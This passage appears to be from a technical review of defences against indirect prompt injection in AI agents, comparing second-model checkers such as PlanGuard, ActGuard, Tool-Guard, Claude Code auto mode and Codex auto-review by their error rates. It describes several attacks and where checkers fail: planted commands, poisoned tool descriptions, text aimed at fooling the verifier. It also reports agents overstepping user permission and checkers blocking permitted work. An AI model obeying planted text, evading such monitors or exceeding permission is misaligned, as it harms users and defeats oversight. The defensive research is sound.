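Parsing every tool result requires extra model calls throughout a task. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) suggests concentrating on the first result. Across 20 scenarios, the study placed a command in the agent's first, second, third, fourth or fifth tool result. On GPT-4o-mini, the command succeeded in 12 of 20 trials at the first result, 4 at the second, 2 at the third and none after that. Cleaning only the first result would have covered 12 of the 18 successes, or 67%.

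The 67% is calculated from the attack results. Rashidi didn't run a filter, so the figure assumes one that removes every injection. With only 18 successful attacks, the true share could plausibly be between 44% and 84%.

The fall after the first result also occurred because the agent often finished before reading the later results. Every scenario needed at most three tools, and in 13 of the 20 trials with a command in the second result, the agent never read that result. When it did read the command, it obeyed 12 of 18 times at the first result, 4 of 7 at the second and 2 of 7 at the third. The agent may have become harder to divert once it had started work, but these numbers are too small to be sure. An agent that reads dozens of pages would see far more of the later commands.

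GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, and the pattern did not appear on the study's other model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which never carried out a planted command at any position. But in 9 of the 20 trials with a command in the first result, Claude Haiku 4.5 didn't call a tool, so part of its perfect score came from not doing the task.

A list of alarming words would be a poor filter for that first result. Commands claiming urgent authority succeeded in 12 of 20 trials, but commands that assigned the agent a new role succeeded in 15, and plainly worded ones still succeeded in 5. The first result is also not always the most dangerous. In file-reading tasks, the agent had to search for a file before opening it, and commands succeeded in 2 of 4 trials at the first result and 3 of 4 at the second. Rashidi recommends cleaning at least the first two results for such tasks, and notes that an attacker who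 knows where the cleaning stops can target the next result.

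## Choosing a design for the second-model check

A second model that checks an action before the agent carries it out can stop attacks that an input filter misses. A planted note on a recipe page may look harmless and still lead to an obviously wrong action, such as emailing the user's address to a stranger. But the second model is also a language model, so planted text can mislead it if it reads that text.

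### The main choices

The agent can review its own work in the same conversation, or the software can make a separate model call with a fresh context. The separate call may use the agent's own model or a different one.

The check can cover the whole plan, each action or both. Checking the plan takes one extra call, but the result is out of date as soon as the agent changes the plan. Checking each action covers later changes, but it takes more calls and can miss a step that the agent leaves out, because there is no action to judge. For example, if a planted note makes the lasagne assistant treat the quantities as already scaled, the checker never receives a scaling step.

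The hardest choice is what the checker may read. Suppose the agent is about to add 500 grams of walnuts to the shopping list. A checker that sees only the request and the action can't verify whether the recipe calls for walnuts. One that also reads the recipe page can, but text planted on the page may mislead it in the same way as the agent. Letting the checker read the agent's reasoning has a similar drawback, since the agent may have restated the planted text in its own words.

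A shielded checker can miss many attacks. When Choi and colleagues had a second model compare actions with the user's request, attacks using false data still succeeded 45.4% of the time, compared with 49.1% with no defence.

The developer must also decide what the checker compares the action with. This could be the user's request, a plan made in advance, a prediction of the next step, or the text that the action's details came from. If the checker rejects the action, the software can block it, end the task, ask the user, or have the agent try again.

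### PlanGuard: comparing actions with a clean plan

Gong and Deng (2026), in *PlanGuard*, keep the planner away from outside text. Their isolated planner reads only the user's instruction $I$ and the definitions of the available tools $T$, and lists the actions it expects:

$$S_{\text{ref}} = P(I, T)$$

The agent works normally and may read anything, whereas in plan-then-execute it has to follow a plan fixed in advance. Before each tool call, the software compares the call with the list. It allows an exact match and blocks any tool that isn't on the list. If the tool is on the list but the details differ, a language model reads the instruction, the list, the proposed action and the agent's reasoning, then decides whether the difference is harmless.

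For the lasagne task, the planner might list a web search for "vegetarian lasagne recipe", opening a result, and saving a shopping list. PlanGuard would then treat the assistant's actions roughly like this:

| Action the assistant attempts | Comparison with the list | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Search for "vegetarian lasagne recipe" | Exact match | Allowed |
| Search for "vegetarian lasagne for six" | Same tool, different wording | The model allows it |
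| Email the user's address to a stranger | Tool not on the list | Blocked |
| Save a shopping list that also recommends a grocery app | Same tool, different content | Depends on the model's judgement |
| Save a list with a quantity that someone altered on the recipe page | Same tool, different content | The model allows it, because it hasn't seen the real recipe |

Gong and Deng acknowledge the weakness in the last row. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill that arrived in an email, PlanGuard can confirm that a payment is expected but not who should receive it.

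The test used InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 attack cases, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as both agent and checker. The agent was told to follow any command in a tool's output, so that the model's own resistance to attacks wouldn't hide the effect of the defence.

| Defence | Attack success, direct harm | Attack success, data theft | False positives, direct harm | False positives, data theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
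| None | 56.9% | 88.7% | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| List only | 0% | 0% | 27.0% | 38.0% |
| List and model | 0% | 0% | 1.0% | 3.3% |

The list alone stopped every attack. Adding the model let through harmless actions that the list would have blocked, which lowered the overall false positive rate to 1.49%.

InjecAgent has 17 tools for users' tasks and 62 for attackers' goals, so most attacks probably needed a tool that the user's request didn't call for. The zero is therefore weaker evidence about attacks that use an expected tool with the wrong details, such as paying the wrong person. Gong and Deng measured false positives but not how many tasks the agent finished. They acknowledge that the planner and the verifier add model calls, but didn't measure the extra time or cost.

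PlanGuard argues that its defense would resist adaptive attacks but does not test any. Outside text can't reach the planner, which is a strong argument as long as the tool definitions are trustworthy. PlanGuard also argues that an attacker would struggle to mislead the verifier, because the agent would have to copy persuasive text into a tool's input, where format checks on dates or account numbers would reject it. This argument is less convincing because format checks do little for free text, such as the body of an email, and the verifier also reads the agent's reasoning, which planted text may already have influenced.

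### ActGuard: tracing an action to its source

A list made at the start can't anticipate everything the agent will find. *ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on AgentDyn, a set of long tasks in which outside text often contains legitimate instructions. Without attacks, step-by-step predictions were right 59 to 72% of the time, depending on the model, while plans for the whole task matched only 10 to 16% of the time. Under attack, the whole-task plans never matched. The two measures aren't equally demanding, because a whole plan has many more chances to be wrong. PlanGuard also needs only a list of permitted actions, not their exact order.

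ActGuard therefore predicts one step ahead and investigates surprises:

1. Each time the agent chooses an action, it also names one to three tools that it is likely to use next.
2. Before the next action runs, the software compares its tool with that prediction. A mismatch is not grounds for refusal, because the agent may have a good reason to change course.
3. If the tool is unexpected, the software looks through earlier tool results for the passages that led to it. If the tool is expected, it looks for the source of the action's details, such as an address or a web link.
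4. A verifier reads the request, the action, the earlier tool results and the selected passages, and identifies any planted instructions.
5. The software masks those instructions, the agent chooses its action again, and the check repeats. Each action gets at most two repairs.

To find the passages behind an unexpected tool, ActGuard temporarily removes them one at a time. Let $\ell(f)$ be the log-probability of choosing tool $f$, averaged over the tokens in its name, and let $\ell_{-s}(f)$ be the same quantity with passage $s$ removed. The score for a passage is

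$$\Delta(s) = [\ell(f_{\text{chosen}}) - \ell_{-s}(f_{\text{chosen}})] - [\ell(f_{\text{expected}}) - \ell_{-s}(f_{\text{expected}})]$$

A positive score means the passage favoured the chosen tool over the expected one. Suppose the lasagne assistant tries to send an email when the expected action was to save a list. If removing one sentence from the recipe page makes sending the email less likely and saving the list more likely, that sentence goes to the verifier. A small local model estimates these probabilities, so the method doesn't need access to the agent's own probabilities.

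AgentDyn has 60 ordinary tasks and 560 attack cases. With GPT-5-mini as the verifier, the results were:

| Agent's model | Attack success without ActGuard | Attack success with ActGuard | Ordinary tasks completed without ActGuard | Ordinary tasks completed with ActGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% | 2.1% | 46.7% | 48.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.1% | 2.3% | 5.0% | 26.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5.4% | 0% | 70.0% | 60.0% |

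ActGuard greatly reduced attacks on GPT-4o-mini with no loss of useful work. The tradeoff was worse on DeepSeek V4 Flash, which completed the most tasks and already resisted most attacks. With ActGuard, the DeepSeek agent completed 36 of the 60 ordinary tasks, compared with 42 without it.

The large improvement on Gemini 2.5 Flash probably came from ActGuard's new prompt for the agent, not from the check. The prompt tells the agent to keep working until the task is done and to treat outside content as untrusted. It may also explain some of the fall in successful attacks, but it can't explain all of it, because attack success on one group of tasks rose from 3.0% to 24.5% when Wang and colleagues turned off only the search for the source of an action's details.

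On AgentDojo, whose tasks are shorter, ActGuard cut the attack success rate with GPT-4o-mini from 33.9% to 0.4%. In the cost comparison on AgentDyn, it increased token costs by about 26% and roughly doubled the time per task, from 53.5 to 105.7 seconds.

Wang and colleagues ran two adaptive attacks. The first repeated the planted text many times so that some copies might escape the search. Attack success didn't rise, but with many copies the agent spent so long on repairs that it failed to finish some tasks, so an attacker who only wants to obstruct the user could still do some damage. The second attack added text telling the verifier to classify the passage as harmless. That didn't raise attack success either, but the test used one fixed wording, so it is weak evidence about an attacker who keeps revising the text until it works.

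### Isolated planning against poisoned tool descriptions

PlanGuard's planner trusts the tool definitions, but an outside company may have written them. In *Think Twice Before You Act*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied attacks that hide instructions in one tool's description to make the agent misuse another tool. In their example, the description of an account-backup tool leads the agent to email account details during a bank transfer, even though it never uses the backup tool.

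The Tool-Guard defence runs two checks on each proposed tool call, neither of which reads the tool descriptions. The alignment check uses only the user's request and the actions that have already passed to assess whether the new action is a sensible next step. The suspicion check searches the full record, including tool results, for sensitive details with no clear source, such as an unfamiliar recipient.

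This design splits the trade-off between two calls. Text in a tool result might mislead the suspicion check, but the action would still have to pass the alignment check, which hasn't read that text. Attacks that change only a detail remain hard to catch, because a false account number from a web page has a source and may therefore pass the suspicion check. Shi and colleagues tested poisoned descriptions, not poisoned tool results.

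If a call fails either check, the software moves the called tool to a separate list and plans the step again. This time it queries the planner once for each list, showing it only the descriptions of the tools on that list. In the bank example, the email tool and the poisoned description are now in separate queries, so the agent keeps all its tools but the description can no longer influence how it uses email.

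On AgentDojo's 97 tasks, Tool-Guard cut attack success with GPT-4o-mini from 10.3% to zero. Over five repeated runs, the average was 0.8% for that model, 1.5% for GPT-4o and 0.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Shi and colleagues also report very low rates on ASB, a benchmark with more than 400 tools. They then removed parts of the system, using GPT-4o, to find out what each contributed:

| Version | Attack success | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
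|---|---|---|---|
| Checks and separate tool lists | 2.1% | 72.2% | 58.8% |
| Checks, with refused tools hidden from the planner | 3.1% | 62.9% | 41.2% |
| Checks only | 2.1% | 55.7% | 26.8% |

The checks provide nearly all the security, but what happens after a refusal greatly affects how much useful work the agent completes. Under attack, the agent completed more than twice as many tasks with separate tool lists as with the checks alone. The full system used about 1.45 times as many tokens as an undefended agent and took about 3.7 times as long.

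Shi and colleagues tested adaptive attacks too. Adding false justifications to the descriptions never worked against the defended agent. They also tried two automated methods that repeatedly rewrite an attack, assuming that the attacker knew how the defence worked. One method succeeded on 2 of the 97 tasks and the other on none. These results are stronger evidence than an argument that such attacks would fail, but the tests used GPT-4o-mini, which was among the models least vulnerable to the original attack, and even the best automated method succeeded only 15.5% of the time without a defence.

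### AlignmentCheck: reading the agent's reasoning

AlignmentCheck is part of LlamaFirewall, Meta's open-source set of safeguards for agents. According to Meta's *AlignmentCheck* documentation, it reads the agent's whole record, including its reasoning, and compares that record with the user's stated goal. Because it follows the agent over several steps, it can catch attacks in which each piece of text looks harmless on its own. If the agent departs from the goal, the software stops the agent.

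The checker is another Meta model, Llama 4 Maverick, according to the news article *Cybersecurity for Agents*. On a private dataset, it caught 83% of attacks with a false positive rate of 2.5%. If that rate applied separately to each action, an agent taking 20 harmless actions would have about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) report in *LlamaFirewall* that the full framework cut average attack success on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.7% across ten models. The framework also includes an input filter, Prompt Guard 2, so the reduction can't all be attributed to AlignmentCheck. They give no figures for useful work lost or added cost, and mention no adaptive attacks. They say Meta uses the framework in production but call AlignmentCheck "still experimental".

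This design requires the agent's written reasoning to be available and to reflect what the agent will do. Some providers hide their models' reasoning, and Ye and colleagues' account of newer models is a reason to rely less on written reasoning.

*AGENTARMOR* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes more use of the record's structure. The software turns the record into a graph of the prompts, tool results and data that each action depended on, then applies security rules to the graph. Wang, Liu and colleagues report that this cut attack success on AgentDojo to 3% and reduced useful work by about one percentage point. The software still has to infer some of those dependencies, so it can be wrong about where an action came from.

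### Self-review or a separate call

Having the agent review itself takes little compute, and the agent already has all the relevant context. But planted text that has influenced its actions may also influence its verdict. Self-examination helped little in Nakash and colleagues' tests, and in *Breaking Agents* it detected none of the loop attacks.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that a model's rating of an action depends on where the action appears. Ten models rated the same actions both in their own earlier turn, as when an agent reviews its last step, and in a user's message in a new conversation. Models generally rated an action as safer or more correct when it appeared in their own turn. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve a code change that had followed a prompt injection when the change appeared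 in its own turn.

Merely telling the model that it had written the action had little effect. Where the action appeared in the conversation mattered much more, and the bias was strongest when the model had actually produced the action. Longer reasoning didn't consistently help.

Models judging whether their own code was correct had an AUROC of 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 when the code was in an earlier turn, and 0.89 when they wrote and rated it in the same response. Some individual errors were much larger. Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave the leak of a confidential document a risk score of 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when it reviewed its own action.

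A separate call can help even if it uses the same model. A developer who relies on self-review should test it on actions the agent has just taken. Testing on a fixed set of examples written by people or other models can make a poor self-reviewer look reliable, because self-review bias is much weaker on those examples.

Yu and colleagues make the case for self-review in *Spider-Sense*. Their agent watches for signs of danger as it works and starts a closer check only when it notices one. The software first compares the suspicious text with a database of known attacks. If there is no close match, a language model examines the text. On their own benchmark, with Qwen-Max as the agent's model, this did much better than two systems that use separate guards:

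| Defence | Attack success | False positives | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Spider-Sense* | 13.6% | 10.4% | 8% |
| GuardAgent | 33.3% | 22.5% | 251% |
| AGrail | 33.0% | 24.9% | 381% |

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, *Spider-Sense* let through 9.5% of attacks but had nearly twice the false positive rate, 19.1%, and added 37% to the time. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of self-review, because *Spider-Sense* has a database of known attacks built for the four stages that the benchmark tests. It does show how much time a system can save by not checking everything. But the agent decides when to start the check, so an attack it doesn't notice also avoids the closer inspection. Khullar and colleagues provide better evidence on the choice of reviewer, because they kept the action the same and changed only how they presented it.

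### Do models from one family share blind spots?

If two models tend to make the same mistakes, the checker will approve many of the agent's errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If their error rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, that happens at a rate of

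$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 10% of cases. The formula gives these rates for different checkers:

| Checker's error rate | Correlation | Both are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0.5% |
| 5% | 0.36 | 2.9% |
| 5% | 0.26 | 2.2% |
| 2.5% | 0.36 | 1.9% |

The correlations in this example are averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured, 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Halving the checker's error rate helps more here than choosing a checker from another family.

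Their measurements on 15 open models from five families agree. They used classifiers that read each model's hidden states to estimate whether it treats a claim as true. With one type of classifier, both models in a same-family pair accepted a false claim 9.8% of the time, compared with 8.9% for pairs from different families. With another type, the same-family rate was slightly lower, at 8.4% against 8.9%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of models mattered far more than whether they shared a family.

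A more accurate checker makes fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them may be ones the agent also makes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more alike among accurate models, and among models that share a developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable.

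All three studies concern ordinary errors, not attacks. An attacker can look for text that misleads both models, and the reruns in Dziemian and colleagues' competition showed that attacks on one developer's model can also work on another's. The same text may therefore mislead both models even when the checker comes from another developer.

ActGuard's tests offer a small direct comparison on injections. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini throughout, while Wang and colleagues changed the verifier:

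| Verifier | Attack success | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, the agent's own model | 1.6% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.1% | 47.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.3% | 42.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 2.5% | 39.5% |

The fewest attacks succeeded when the agent's own model was the verifier, although the range across verifiers was only about 9 to 14 successes in 560 cases. But about 31% of the passages it flagged were harmless, compared with 12.5% for GPT-5-mini, and masking them removed information the agent needed. On these attacks, the verifier's accuracy mattered more than whether it came from the same model family as the agent.

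## Judging the second-model check by results in deployed agents

PlanGuard, ActGuard and Tool-Guard have results only from benchmarks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google run second-model checks in products that people use for real work, and Anthropic and OpenAI have published error rates.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, provides the most evidence on second-model checks in deployed agents. In its auto mode, a second model approves or refuses actions in place of the user. Anthropic introduced auto mode as an option in March 2026. By November it was the default mode for interactive sessions on every subscription plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

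### How auto mode works

Without auto mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Users accept 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), and people who see many of them stop reading closely. Auto mode replaces most of the requests with this procedure:

1. When a tool returns a result, a probe scans it before the agent reads it. If the text looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the probe adds a warning to treat the content as suspect and go back to what the user asked for. The agent still receives the result.
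2. When the agent proposes an action, fixed rules let some kinds through unchecked. These include reading and searching files, updating the to-do list, and editing files in the project folder, where the user can review changes through version control.
3. Other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to the checker. Its first stage gives a one-word answer, with instructions to lean towards blocking.
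4. If the first stage flags the action, the model judges the same material again, this time reasoning before it decides.
5. If the checker refuses, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route without working around the refusal. After 3 refusals in a row or 20 in total, Claude Code stops and turns to the user. If no user is present, it ends the job.

The checker does not review updates to the to-do list, so a false step can enter the agent's plan. The checker evaluates that step only when the agent tries to carry it out.

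The checker reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's messages so that the agent can't argue for a bad action, and tool results so that planted text can't reach the checker. Anthropic gives the example of a file containing instructions to send secrets to an outside address. The checker never reads the file, but the upload conflicts with the user's request regardless of what prompted it. Like other checkers shielded from such text, this one can't tell where a detail came from, such as whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up.

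Anthropic also tested the checker with more information and with less. When the checker could see the agent's messages and tool results, it did worse on overeager actions, possibly because the agent's account of its actions influenced the checker's decisions. When it saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had clearly requested. Anthropic gives no figures for either version.

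The checker also runs when the agent hands part of a job to a second agent. Inside the second agent, the first agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so almost any task would look authorised. The checker therefore judges the task before the handoff, while it can still compare the task with the user's request. It also reviews the second agent's actions when that agent returns its work, but at that point the checker can only add a warning.

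### Error rates at each stage

Anthropic tested the checker on three sets of actions:

| Test set | What the rate measures | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data thefts | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

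If practically all of the 10,000 real actions were harmless, the first stage wrongly flagged about 850 and the second stage reduced that to 40. The second stage checks only the actions the first flagged, so it can clear false alarms but can't catch a dangerous action that the first stage let through. It also clears some dangerous actions by mistake, which raised the number of missed data thefts from 18 to 57. The two stages together missed about 9 of the 52 overeager actions.

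The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 overeager actions, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%. The first-stage figure of 6.6% doesn't match any whole number of cases out of 52, so it may be an average over several runs.

Even if the check wrongly refuses only 0.4% of harmless actions, an agent that takes 200 harmless actions subject to it has about a 55% chance of at least one wrong refusal, assuming errors are independent. Anthropic considers this tolerable because a wrong refusal usually requires only one retry and doesn't end the session.

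In each of the 52 overeager actions, the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had allowed. None was an injection. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that uses a credential it happened to find. The company collected the cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. It tuned the checker to overeager behaviour and honest mistakes because it had real examples of both. The synthetic thefts are closer to what an attacker would want, but Anthropic describes them as generated attempts, not as the actions of an agent misled by planted text.

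### Mistaking related approval for consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission for an action that the words didn't cover. For example, one user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the checker took this as consent to overwrite the project's shared history. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the checker applied that approval to the new one.

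A request for a shopping list does not give the lasagne assistant permission to order the ingredients, even if the two are closely related. Anthropic tried to correct the error by rewording the checker's prompt, but every change it tried did more harm than good.

A checker that treats a related request as consent may also approve too many of the linked, injected steps that Patlan and colleagues tested, although Anthropic's test sets don't measure this.

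### Comparison with human approval

A 17% miss rate may still be an improvement if people miss more. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a direct comparison. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

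The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%). Auto mode refused 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the remaining figures follow by subtraction:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode refused | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so adding this kind of human review to the checker would have helped very little. The testers also became less careful over a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

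The study measures habitual approval by people whose own work was not at stake, so careful reviewers might do much better. Anthropic reports results only for the dangerous commands, where a checker that refused everything would have scored 100%. To judge the 89%, readers also need a false positive rate from the same test. The 0.4% from March comes from a different set of actions and an earlier version of the checker.

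Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026, using accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded the harm in sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged. Of these, 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. This is weaker evidence than the controlled study because users choose their own mode, and some may choose manual approval for their riskiest work.

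People seem to pay more attention to plans than to single actions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, but only 3% of requests to approve a single action. Users probably reject many of those plans because they want something different, not because they spot a danger. Even so, a person who reads the plan has a chance to notice an injected step that they would approve without much thought if it were one request among dozens.

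Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Some customers do, according to Anthropic's collection of customer stories, *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026). An engineer at the software company Gusto goes back to checking each action by hand when working on live infrastructure. Gusto also found at least one refusal in about 10% of its session transcripts, but readers can't tell from that figure how many of the refusals were correct.

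### Comparable checks in Codex and Chrome

OpenAI's Codex normally works inside a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and networks the agent can reach. Auto-review, released in April 2026, is a separate agent that reviews Codex's requests to go beyond those limits. Actions inside the sandbox run without review.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation says that the reviewer reads the user's messages, the agent's visible messages, and relevant tool calls and outputs, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look up missing facts, though it rarely does. It has more evidence than Claude Code's checker about where a detail came from, but is also more exposed to planted text. Codex interrupts the agent after 3 refusals in a row, or 10 within the last 50 reviews.

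*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the workload with figures from use inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which refused 7. The agent found a safer way to continue in 4 of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other 3.

They also report several error rates:

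- The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that OpenAI staff had approved themselves. This suggests a false positive rate of about 1%, though Anthropic's testers showed that a person's approval is poor proof that an action is harmless.
- It refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions.
- It refused 99.3% of synthetic injection cases that involved running an attacker's code, exposing secrets or uploading data. The rate fell to 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and tampering with data.

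Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer mostly allowed the additional cases because they weren't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. A defender who cares about deleted files should still use the lower figure. In OpenAI's red-teaming, where people and automated systems attack a product to find its weaknesses, the reviewer also approved some commands it should have refused.

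Google's check receives the least information of the three. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes the User Alignment Critic, a separate model built with Gemini that judges each action Chrome's browsing agent proposes. The critic receives only metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content, so a malicious page can't send it instructions directly. If the action doesn't serve the user's goal, the critic vetoes it and sends feedback to the planner, which tries again. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user. A variant of the critic judges whether a new website is relevant before the agent may visit it.

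Neither Parker's post nor Google's later description of the critic, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026), gives its error rates. Parker writes that Google's automated tests measure how often attacks on the Chrome agent succeed, but doesn't include the results. Without error rates, a defender can assess the critic's design but not how often it blocks a legitimate purchase or lets a harmful one through.

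### Attacks on auto mode

Apollo Research, an AI safety company in the UK, attacked auto mode in a two-week pilot with Anthropic. It inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared a set of successful ones. Anthropic then strengthened the checker, mainly by giving it more facts about what it was protecting, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved changes. These facts help the checker judge an action without exposing it to web pages and other tool results.

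Apollo tested the new version of the checker on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never received. It caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The result on the separate set is good evidence that the improvement extends beyond the attacks Anthropic had studied. Anthropic doesn't report how the changes affected false positives, or whether it paid Apollo.

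The August post reports tests of Claude Code and Codex that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The company ran 72 indirect injection scenarios 10 times each, using attacks optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not in the reported results. Anthropic had no access to the scenarios beforehand. In real use, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as financial fraud or the theft of sensitive data.

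| Agent | Attack success without automatic checks | Attack success with automatic checks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models in auto mode. But if the 0.09% average covers the same three models, it means 2 successes in 2,160 attempts, which left auto mode almost nothing to stop. The low success rate is mostly due to the models themselves. Zero successes in 720 attempts also doesn't prove that the true rate is zero.

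The Codex figures are better evidence that a check can stop injections, because GPT-5.6 Sol was much more vulnerable without one. Successful injections fell from 137 to 42 out of 720 with the check. Some of that reduction may be due to the sandbox, since the Codex mode without automatic review also has no sandbox.

The comparison between the two products is less certain. Anthropic paid for it, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. Trajectory Labs also connected both agents to the same simple browser tools, so the test did not include the protections in each company's own browser extension.

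The day after the August figures came out, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) responded in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. He accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands and asked for more independent confirmation of the injection results. Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got an attack past auto mode in 10 of 15 trials, by the count in Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*. Anthropic told him that the behaviour was working as designed, according to Constantin (2026) in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page*.

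### When the user's permission is unclear

Independent researchers have mostly tested these checkers on a different problem, where the user's aim is clear but it is unclear how much they have permitted. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 such requests for *Measuring the Permission Gate*, covering jobs like cancelling tasks and deleting old files. In April, auto mode let through 81% of the actions that exceeded what the user had permitted.

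Part of the problem was that the checker skipped edits to files in the project folder, which made up 93 of the 253 actions that changed something. Agents often used such edits to do what they would otherwise have done with a command. Of the 160 actions it did judge, the checker missed 70.3% of those that went too far and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their results and Anthropic's 17% to the different kind of task.

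Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, used the same 128 requests in November to find out why checkers miss so much. They tested Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. As the agents worked, their checkers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond the user's permission. But 132 of these 143 actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in any tool output. In one case, the user asked the agent to delete old files from certain experiments, but the checker had no way of knowing that the answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files.

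The researchers then added a statement of the permitted scope to each request and resubmitted the same actions:

| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | Out-of-scope actions approved, scope stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Permitted actions blocked, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
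| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which changing the threshold could not have achieved. The Claude Code figures come from only 24 out-of-scope actions, and the number missed under the original requests varied from 10 to 16 over three rounds of checking. The drop to 2 is well below that range.

Stating the scope also changed what the agents tried to do. In a rerun of all the tasks with the statements included, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. The statements were complete and correct because they came from the benchmark's answer key, whereas users writing their own would leave things out.

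Some of the remaining errors occurred because the checker couldn't read the information it needed. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, and the owner's name may appear only in an earlier tool result, which the Claude Code and Qwen Code checkers don't receive. In a separate comparison using nine models as checkers, access to tool outputs cut misses from 9% to 2% when the scope was stated explicitly, but didn't help overall when it wasn't. The tool outputs contained no planted text, so the comparison doesn't measure the risk that such text could mislead a checker that reads them.

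Codex's reviewer, which rates each action separately for authorisation and risk, made a different mistake. In one run with the scope stated, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions low on authorisation and medium on risk, but approved 16 of them anyway, usually on the grounds that the damage would be small or reversible.

Using a stronger checking model did not consistently improve results. Trębacz and colleagues report that more powerful models did better in OpenAI's tests. But when Yang and colleagues switched to stronger models without stating the scope, Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more actions. With Claude Opus 5.5 as its checker, Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the model declined to answer any of the 197 second-stage requests and the software treats a missing verdict as a refusal. In another set of tasks, wrong refusals rose from 23 to 134 of 224 permitted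 actions.

Those 224 actions came from AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks, which contain planted instructions. Each of the three agents ran 244 such cases, and none sent its checker an out-of-scope action, so the runs can't show whether the checkers would have caught a successful injection. On this unfamiliar work, Claude Code's checker blocked about 12% of the permitted actions, Qwen Code's about 13% and Codex's 0.7%. Anthropic's figure of 0.4% came from its own employees' sessions, so a team whose agents do other kinds of work will probably see a different rate.

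## Limiting what a missed step can do

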